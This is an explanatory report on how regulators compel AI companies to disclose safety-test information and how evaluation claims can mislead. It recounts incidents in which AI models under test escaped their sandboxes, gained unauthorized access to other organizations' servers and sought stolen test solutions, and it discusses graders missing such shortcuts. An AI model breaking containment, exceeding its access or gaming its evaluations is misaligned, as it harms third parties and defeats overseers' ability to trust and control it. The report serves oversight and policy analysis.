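# Compulsory information requests to AI companies and how their answers are checked

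## What these requests are and what a company's claim about its tests contains

A compulsory information request is a legal demand for answers, documents or testimony, backed by penalties or a court order. Competition, consumer and securities regulators have long sent such demands to companies of every kind. In recent years the recipients have included AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most of the requests described here come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

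Much of what these authorities want to know concerns safety tests. AI companies test their own models and publish the results, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes their argument that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

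### Four ways a company comes to give information

A company that declines a regulator's voluntary request for information breaks no law, and the regulator can do little except ask again. Before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the risks of its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said at the time that from August requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe.

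With a compulsory information request, the regulator chooses the questions, and the company risks a penalty if it doesn't answer or answers falsely. The same two companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about security incidents in their tests. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

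Under a standing duty to report, the law fixes in advance what every company that meets a definition must record or report, without a regulator having to ask. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes such duties in the AI Act for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, whose failures could do large-scale harm. These providers must assess and reduce risks, protect their models against attack and report serious incidents. In the United States, a government task force on advanced AI announced in October 2026 that all AI companies must give immediate notice of incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The weakness of a standing duty is that the company is usually the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident, and is sometimes the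 only one able to notice it.

Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, securities law also requires it to file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission that describes the risks of its business to investors. Anthropic's filing warned that the company would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny. It also said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Such warnings help investors value the shares, but a regulator can learn little from them about how a particular model did in a particular test.

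### The incidents of summer 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it the week before. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and on July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the earliest incident dated from April and that two of the organizations told Anthropic they had not noticed anything.

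These disclosures gave regulators a reason to ask questions, because the evidence was in the companies' own logs. Anthropic learned of its April incident only in late July, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. A regulator that wants to know whether other companies have similar cases in their files must obtain the files or take the companies' word. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) presents previously undisclosed security incidents as the background to the FTC's investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency opened the investigation that summer. In Brussels, the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which companies lost control of their models, according to the European Commission.

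The incidents do not explain every request. The FTC had asked AI companies about other matters in 2024 and 2025, and the EU would probably have sent a round of requests even without the incidents. Its first round went out on August 24, three weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The round reached far beyond the companies whose models had broken into other people's systems. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* shows that it also covered copyright, which is unrelated to escaped models.

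### The main requests so far

The table uses three legal terms. A 6(b) order requires a company to file a sworn special report. The FTC uses these orders for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. A civil investigative demand is a subpoena the FTC issues when it investigates possible lawbreaking. An Article 91 request is a request for information from the European Commission under the AI Act.

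| Date | Request | Recipients | Subject | Public answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | FTC 6(b) orders | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Investments and partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers | FTC staff report of January 2025; the companies' own answers are not public |
| September 2025 | FTC 6(b) orders | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, X.AI | Chatbots' effects on children and teens, and how the companies test for them | None known |
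| August 24, 2026 | First Article 91 requests | More than 30 AI companies (Borak) | Security, safety and copyright | None known |
| October 2026 | Further Article 91 requests | OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin) | The summer's incidents | None known |
| October 14, 2026 | FTC civil investigative demands | OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi) | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing, privacy policies | None known |
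| October 26, 2026 | FTC demands for testimony | Anthropic executives and individuals at other AI companies (Curi) | Possible harm to consumers | None known |
| November 2026 | Further questions from the Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic (Uuk) | More detail on the incidents and on how hard new models are to monitor | None known |

OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the Commission, which was still assessing their replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The only published product of all these requests is the FTC staff report of January 2025, which is about business partnerships. No company's compelled answer about its safety tests is known to be public.

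### The parts of an evaluation claim

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The testers give the model a set of tasks, record what it does and grade the result. Each attempt at a task is called a run. In the tests that went wrong at Anthropic, the model had to break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, an exercise known in security as "capture the flag". Other evaluations measure the model's willingness to do harm, and for these the testers send harmful requests and count how often it complies.

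An evaluation claim is a company's statement of an evaluation's result and what that result shows. Suppose a company writes that its model complied with 10 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 1%, which is below the company's own limit of 2%. This claim has seven parts, and a mistake in any one of them can make it misleading even though the arithmetic is correct.

Companies test several versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the model as the public gets it, with monitoring and classifiers (separate programs that screen for misuse), from the same model without those safeguards. It also mentions "helpful-only" versions, which lack the model's usual safety training. The 1% could be the rate for any of these versions, and their rates might differ widely. The company may also have changed the model between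 the test and the release, in which case the figure describes a model that nobody uses.

The choice of test requests matters as much. A rate of 1% over 1,000 requests is an average, and if 800 of them were crude requests that almost any current model refuses, and all ten failures were among 200 requests about biological weapons, then the model complied with 5% of the requests that mattered most. A claim about tests also covers the environment in which they were run. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and both Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anyone who had described those tests as sealed off would have made a false statement in good faith, and interviewing honest employees would not have exposed it.

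Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability, for example through prompts, tools and extra training. Someone who sends each of the 1,000 requests once, in plain words, will get fewer harmful answers than a determined attacker who rewords the request, invents an innocent reason for it and tries again. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is, and readers can't tell this from the percentage alone. By contrast, in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI used models that were less likely to refuse and left out the usual classifiers, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

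Then a person or program has to decide what counts as complying. A model may refuse in its first sentence and give half the recipe in its third. In the sample claim, the graders marked 990 answers as refusals. If 11 of those, about one in ninety, actually gave useful help, the true count would be 21 and the rate 2.1%, which is over the limit and turns the pass into a fail. Scoring can also go wrong when the model finds a shortcut. OpenAI's models tried to get the test's solutions, and a scorer that looks only at the final answer would count a stolen solution as evidence of skill.

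The more requests a company tests, the less its figure depends on chance. If the 1,000 requests are a fair sample of the harmful requests that worry the company, 10 failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 0.5% to about 1.8%, just under the 2% limit. One failure in 100 requests also gives 1%, but the range then extends above 5%, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is below the limit. Repeated attempts may also raise a user's success rate. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tried each request ten times would succeed with about 9.6% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If instead the same ten requests always work and the rest never do, the figure stays at 1%. The sample claim does not show which of these is true.

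Small tests can also miss rare behavior altogether. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorized access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of finding none. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs came from a single evaluation and the unauthorized access depended on a faulty setup, but it illustrates how little a clean result from a small test can rule out.

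The company chose the 2% limit itself, so a reader would want to know why it chose that figure and whether it did so before seeing the result. The same ten failures would have exceeded a limit of 0.5%. A failure rate below 2% can also still mean many harmful answers. If users sent the model a million harmful requests, even the reported 1% rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers.

The last part of a claim is the conclusion drawn from the result. The sample claim supports the statement that one version of a model, under certain conditions, complied with 1% of certain requests. It does not support the statement that the model is safe to release, though a company might like it read that way. No user in the summer's incidents had bad intentions. The models were pursuing tasks that their own testers had set, and a low rate of compliance with harmful requests would not have warned anyone of what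 they did. Anthropic was careful on this point in its own account. The newest of its three models stopped its attack once it found evidence that the target was real, while the oldest carried on. Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident. A company that gave a regulator only the first half of that sentence would be making a misstatement, even though every fact in it was true.

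## Choosing the legal power

A regulator that doubts the 1% figure in the sample claim must choose a legal power before it writes any questions. The choice determines who must answer, whether the regulator can ask for testimony or the model itself as well as documents, and how much the public will learn about the request. A company can also challenge a demand that exceeds the legal power it relies on, and may delay its answer by months even if the challenge fails.

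### Two powers of the FTC

The FTC can use a 6(b) order to ask about a company's business, conduct, practices and management without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, so the power suits an agency that is still learning how an industry works. But the process is slow. The five companies that received orders in January 2024 had 45 days to reply, and the staff report came out a year later. That was quick for a 6(b) study. One on social media and video streaming companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024. The FTC Act also bars the agency from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so its reports often combine several companies' answers or leave out detail an outside expert would want.

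With a civil investigative demand, the FTC can require documents, physical objects, written answers and oral testimony. It must have reason to believe that the recipient has something relevant to a possible violation, and the demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply to it. The recipient can be any "legal entity", including a nonprofit, and need not be suspected of the violation. Section 6(b), by contrast, covers a corporation only if it meets the Act's definition, which requires that it be run for its own or its members' profit. This difference matters for AI because some of the best-placed witnesses to a company's tests work at nonprofit evaluators such as METR.

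A recipient normally has at most 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a civil investigative demand. The FTC puts these petitions on the public record, which gives a company that values secrecy a reason to negotiate privately instead. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Material that the FTC obtains through these demands is exempt from freedom of information requests, and the public may see none of it unless the agency sues.

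### Why the FTC's studies stay below ten companies

The Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal law meant to spare the public needless forms, applies when an agency asks identical questions of ten or more "persons", a term that includes companies. The agency must then publish its plan, take comments for 60 days and submit the plan to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which has up to 60 days to decide. An independent commission such as the FTC can override a refusal by majority vote, but it can't skip the process. In September 2013, the FTC announced a plan to question about 25 companies that buy patents to enforce them. OMB approved the plan in August 2014, and the FTC published its report in October 2016.

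The FTC can therefore question at most nine companies without this review. Nine companies received the social media orders of 2020, and nine received orders about supply chain problems in 2021. The limit probably explains both numbers. It does less to explain the size of the AI studies. The January 2024 orders went to the five companies involved in three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic and Google with Anthropic). The chatbot study of September 2025 had seven recipients, including both Instagram and its parent Meta, so the FTC could have added two more.

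Under OMB's regulations, a set of questions that goes to all or most of an industry also counts as going to ten or more recipients, even if the industry has fewer members. An FTC study of every company that trains the most advanced models might therefore need OMB's approval, although only six or seven such companies exist. The Paperwork Reduction Act exempts civil investigative demands and investigations of specific companies. The European Commission has no such limit, and its first round of AI Act requests went to more than 30 companies.

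### What an American court will enforce

The leading case on such demands is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices. After an appeals court upheld most of that order, the agency demanded detailed reports to check whether the companies were obeying it. Morton Salt objected that the FTC was fishing for evidence, but the Supreme Court sided with the FTC. Justice Robert Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A court should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court added that an inquiry could still exceed the agency's power if it was too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject.

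The FTC can easily justify demanding records about a company's published claims, because policing deception is its job. If a company tells customers that its model complied with only 1% of harmful requests, the logs of the 1,000 test runs, the instructions to the graders and the results of earlier attempts are plainly relevant to whether the claim was deceptive. Demanding records about a test whose result the company never published is harder to justify, because the FTC would have to connect the test to some harm to consumers or to something the company told them about its safeguards. A company would likely also object that an order for "all documents about safety" is too indefinite, though in practice the two sides usually negotiate the scope.

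A recent ruling limits the FTC on a different ground, its motive for sending a demand. In 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the news media, reported that advertisements on the social network X appeared beside extremist posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. In *Media Matters v. FTC*, a federal district judge in Washington blocked the demand in August 2025 while the case went on, because she found that the FTC had probably sent it in retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. The FTC appealed. The ruling leaves the *Morton Salt* test unchanged, but it helps recipients because Media Matters got a hearing without waiting for the FTC to take it to court. To make the same argument, OpenAI or Anthropic would need evidence that the FTC was punishing them for something they had said. An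 outside evaluator that publishes critical reports would be closer to Media Matters's position.

### The FTC's demands of October 2026

The FTC has confirmed its investigation but released few details. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), an FTC spokesperson told CBS News on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. A senior official confirmed the investigation to ABC News. The legal question is whether the companies broke the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Neither broadcaster named all the companies or described the conduct under investigation. Two weeks after the CBS statement, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that Anthropic and OpenAI had received subpoenas, but declined to say more.

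Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the FTC's investigation started before OpenAI's unreleased model broke out of its test, the incident that made the investigation famous. The summer's incidents therefore cannot have been the original reason for it, although they soon became one of its main subjects.

Most of what is known about the content of the demands comes from one unnamed person quoted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). According to this person, each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. Asking for both safety records and marketing makes legal sense because the FTC has an ordinary deception case if OpenAI's marketing promised safeguards that its internal records show to be weak. The harm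 an escaped model does to Hugging Face is a less clear basis for a case, since Hugging Face is not obviously a consumer of OpenAI's.

The same source said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify about their products and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. The FTC went ahead with the first plan within two weeks. METR is the only outside organization that the reports name. Capelouto and Gold count it among the targets of the investigation, while Bot Mutiny, citing CBS, lists it among the organizations from which the FTC planned to request information. Receiving a request would not in itself make METR a target, because the FTC can demand records of METR's work with AI companies without suspecting METR of anything. Demanding those records would be a sensible way to check the companies' own accounts.

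Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" and that no statement from Anthropic had appeared. The FTC has not published the demands.

### From an Article 91 request to the Commission's own tests

The European Commission can move more directly from asking questions to testing. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation the Act requires providers to keep, or for any further information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The law sets no standard deadline.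 A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the company remains fully responsible for the answers.

The AI Act's Scientific Panel can also initiate a request if one third of its members (20 of 60) authorize it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission then decides whether to send it, and may do so only if the panel needs the information for its work.

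Article 91 is narrower than a civil investigative demand in two ways. It covers only the provider, so the Commission could not use it to question METR or the outside firm that supplied Anthropic's faulty test environment. It also gives the Commission no power to summon an engineer to testify under oath. Constantin reports that the Commission has so far used it to ask about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Stanciuc, in its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic the Commission also asked whether the intrusions had affected any organization based in the EU.

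If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks without showing that the answers were insufficient, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can demand access through the interface that software developers use (the API) or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

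In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how much access this means. The Commission can demand the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. It can also demand access to the computers that host the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. This can include every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the company can't see their questions and prepare for them. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

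Companies have some protection. When the Commission chooses an outside expert, it must look at the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the company under evaluation can object that the expert is not independent. Experts must keep business secrets confidential. If the Commission later wants to fine the company, it must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond. Without first opening formal proceedings, the Commission can request information, test a model or, in an urgent case, temporarily keep a model off the market. Keeping a model off the market requires only a finding that the company appears, at first sight, to have broken the rules.

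These powers exist in law, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic it had so far only requested information. The AI Office may also find it hard to use such wide access well, since only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to an earlier report by Agence Europe.

### Whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing

OpenAI's model had not been released when it broke into Hugging Face, which may put the incident outside the AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they go on the market or into service. The related introductory recital (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) extends the exemption to product-oriented research and testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably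 falls outside the Act's reporting duty for this reason. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers disagreed about what this means for a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, with a view to gathering data. That describes a deliberate trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients. A test that its designers meant to keep inside a simulation fits the definition badly,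 even if the model then reaches real servers, as it did at Hugging Face.

The Commission relies on a different argument. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act gives this view some support. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. It would be odd for lawmakers to require this notice if nothing else in the law applied to the model yet.

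*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, shows where this argument is weakest. The duties that last for a model's whole life apply only to models the Act covers, and whether it covers a model that never leaves the company is a separate question. If the Commission is right only about models that are eventually released, whether the Act applied to a test in July could depend on a release decision the company makes in December.

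Pistillo also examines whether the Act could apply through its coverage of AI systems that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union", which could include a system that only the company's own staff use. On this reading, Apollo Research treats experiments as exempt until the first deployment of any kind, inside the company or outside, but does not exempt use by employees after that point. A hacking test looks more like an exempt experiment, unless OpenAI's staff were already using the same model for their work. The words "in the Union" are a further obstacle if those staff work in San Francisco. Another is that the definition covers AI systems, while the disputed duties apply to models.

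In practice the Commission has acted as though the Act applies. Soares reports that it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty is to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

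On the wording alone, I think the companies have the better argument about isolated tests of unreleased models, and the Commission has the better one about the safeguards of a company that already sells powerful models in the EU.

The dispute matters more for punishing companies than for asking them questions. Both companies have models on the EU market, so the Commission can ask about their tests to judge how well they manage those models' risks. Refusing a request is itself punishable (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company that refused because the test was exempt would risk a fine by relying on a contested reading of the law.

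### Reporting duties in US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

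The definition of such an incident is narrow, however. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that California's law did not require it to report the intrusion.

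New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, imposes similar duties, and will later add independent audits. These laws mainly help a regulator check an evaluation claim by creating dated company statements that investigators can later compare with internal records. State attorneys general can make this comparison because they have their own powers to demand documents under consumer protection law. A group of them sued OpenAI on the same day that the FTC sent its demands.

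### Federal reporting, past and proposed

For about a year the US government required some AI developers to report the results of safety tests. President Joe Biden ordered the reports in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defense. Companies training models above the same 10²⁶ threshold had to report their training plans, their measures for protecting the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule. A president could revive the scheme with a new order, as long as Congress renews the Defense Production Act, most of which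 otherwise expires.

The federal demand of October 2026 for incident reports has a less certain legal basis. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced it after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The demand also requires companies to fix the cause of an incident. Curi's account mentions no statute that authorizes it. If there is none, a company that doesn't report risks displeasing the government and perhaps losing government contracts, but not a penalty for failing to report. The bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner put forward in September 2026 gives no agency new power unless Congress passes it.

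### Britain and Australia

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can demand information under the Online Safety Act 2023 from online services and from other people who appear to hold it. It can also interview people, commission a report from an outside expert and require a company to let Ofcom watch its systems at work. These powers are stronger than those in Article 91, but Parliament wrote them for social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so they cover a chatbot only if it fits one of the Act's categories. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can require online services to report on how they meet the government's safety expectations. In October 2025 it sent notices to four makers of AI companions, including Character Technologies, asking how they protect children. It usually publishes a summary of the answers, which makes it the most open of these regulators. Neither regulator's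 power is well suited to asking whether a model can help build a weapon.

### Which power suits which aim

An agency that wants to compare how several companies grade refusals should use a 6(b) order or a round of Article 91 requests, because identical questions make the answers comparable. If it suspects that one company's 1% figure is false, a civil investigative demand is better, because the FTC can get the logs, question the person who ran the test and ask an outside evaluator for its copy of the results. Only the European Commission has an express power to have its own testers examine the model, under Article 92, and the FTC Act has no counterpart. Reporting duties are best for learning quickly that something has happened.

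| Power | Who must answer | What the regulator can get | Timing | Secrecy | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC 6(b) order | Companies; ten or more only after OMB review | Sworn written reports | 45 days to reply in 2024; one to four years to a report | Trade secrets protected; public report possible | Comparing practices across an industry |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Anyone with relevant material, including nonprofits | Documents, objects, answers, testimony | Deadline in the demand; longer if the company goes to court | Confidential, but petitions against it are public | Investigating a suspected false claim |
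| Article 91 request | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Documentation and further information | Deadline in the request | Business secrets protected | Checking compliance, alone or across many companies |
| Article 92 evaluation | The provider of the model | Access to the model, up to weights and staff-level access | Deadline in the access decision | Business secrets protected; company logging can be off | Testing the model independently |
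| State reporting duties | Developers of the most advanced models | Safety frameworks and incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | California's incident reports are not public | Early warning and a dated record |
| Defense Production Act scheme (lapsed) | Developers above the computing threshold | Training plans, security measures, red-team results | Ongoing; quarterly under the proposed rule | Confidential | Routine federal knowledge of test results |
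| Federal incident demand of October 2026 | All AI companies | Notice of incidents | Immediate | Unclear | Early warning, if companies cooperate |
| Ofcom and eSafety notices | Mainly online services | Information; in Britain also interviews and demonstrations | Deadline in the notice | eSafety usually publishes a summary | Harm to users, especially children |

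## Writing the request and getting a full answer

The FTC published the full text of its September 2025 order to seven makers of companion chatbots, so anyone questioning an AI company about its safety tests can study the agency's wording. The FTC has kept its October 2026 demands secret, and most of what is known about the European Commission's requests comes from speeches, interviews and spokespeople.

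### The order to the chatbot makers

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) is 18 pages long and contains 23 numbered questions, called "specifications". Most cover the period since January 1, 2022. Many concern revenue, user numbers, advertising, complaints and personal data. Specifications 11 to 14 deal with testing and with measures to reduce harm.

The order defines 32 terms, mostly to stop companies from leaving things out. An "AI companion" is any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. OpenAI therefore could not leave out ChatGPT by calling it an assistant. A "negative impact" is any actual or potential adverse effect, so the order also covers tests that revealed a danger before it hurt anyone. "Document" includes drafts, Slack messages, code repositories and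 work material on employees' own phones.

The companies had 45 days to file their reports. Within the first 14 days, each had to tell FTC staff whether it held all the requested information. If it didn't, it had to identify, orally and in writing, every question it could not fully answer and give the names and addresses of everyone who held the missing information. In a request about safety tests, the list might include an outside firm like the one that supplied Anthropic's faulty test environment. The FTC would then have a month to approach that firm before the company's answer was due. The FTC also told companies not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries, which probably explains why Instagram received an order separate from Meta's.

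A company that could answer only part of a question had to give what it had and explain what was missing and why. Without this duty, the FTC couldn't tell whether a missing test result never existed or the company had left it out.

Finally, an official who had prepared the report from the company's records, or supervised that work, had to swear to it. The official did not need to have seen any of the tests, and could honestly swear to a wrong number supplied by an engineer. The company also had to provide the names of the people who prepared the response or supervised the work (specification 1) and all the documents they relied on (specification 23), which would help FTC staff trace the error.

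### The questions about testing

In specification 11, the FTC asked how each product works and how the company tested it before release. Some parts have short, definite answers, such as which model the product uses, who developed it and when. The FTC also asked for the filters and system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user types anything) behind the 25 most popular characters in each age group. Staff could compare these with how the live product behaves. But a company could answer another part, how it "trained, fine-tuned, tested, red-teamed, audited, or analyzed" its model, with many pages of general description.

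The same specification requires the company to list every safeguard it considered or tested before release, and to say whether it adopted each one and, if not, why. This question works well because engineers usually discuss rejected ideas in writing, and the FTC's definition of a document includes those discussions. If a company left a rejected safeguard off its list, its own Slack messages could contradict its answer.

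The FTC came closest to asking for an evaluation claim in Specification 12. For each assessment before release, it asked for the product version, its deployment date, the harms the company looked for, and the main metrics and thresholds. It also asked for the job titles of the people who did the work and of whoever approved the release. If the company in the sample claim had received this question, it would have had to disclose the model version and the 2% limit.

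The company might not have had to list the 10 failures, because the FTC's checklist has no item for the measured result. The FTC would have to rely on its general instruction that companies describe each assessment in detail and produce documents "sufficient to show" it. That phrase lets a company choose which documents prove a fact. This saves work for a simple fact like a launch date, but for a disputed test result the company might choose a summary slide over the logs.

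The checklist also has no line for the date of the test, so the answer might not show whether the company set its limit before or after seeing the result. Specification 19 requires start and end dates, but only for research the company hasn't described elsewhere. The FTC asked for the testers' job titles rather than their names, so it would have to go back to the company to find a witness.

Specifications 13 and 14 cover the period after release. The FTC asked how each company watches for harm, for example through automated classifiers, human reviewers or complaints. The answers are likely to be mostly prose. The companies also had to give the results of any safeguard tests and list the safeguards they had added or removed, so a company that had quietly dropped a filter would have had to disclose it. The FTC has not published the answers, so outsiders can't tell which of these questions got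 full answers.

### What the European Commission asked, round by round

The Commission titled its requests of August 24, 2026 "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. The AI Act does not make this distinction, but Euractiv describes a similar sequence in which the Commission sends a new request if a company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer the new one.

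Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, wrote that the request was more complicated than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating their models and reducing that risk.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's main safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. Only some developers of the most advanced models received these questions, while the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies.

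As Virkkunen described them, the August questions were about companies' general practices, and a company could answer them by sending its policies. Policies would have been poor evidence in Anthropic's case, because the company wrongly believed its tests were sealed off from the internet.

The Commission therefore still needed to find out what had gone wrong in the summer's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although a regulator must know this to tell whether a company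 tested the model that Europeans use.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches, including whether the breaches had affected any organization in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of the two companies. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen had already publicly confirmed that both had received requests. She said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, but it is unclear whether those were part of the August round.

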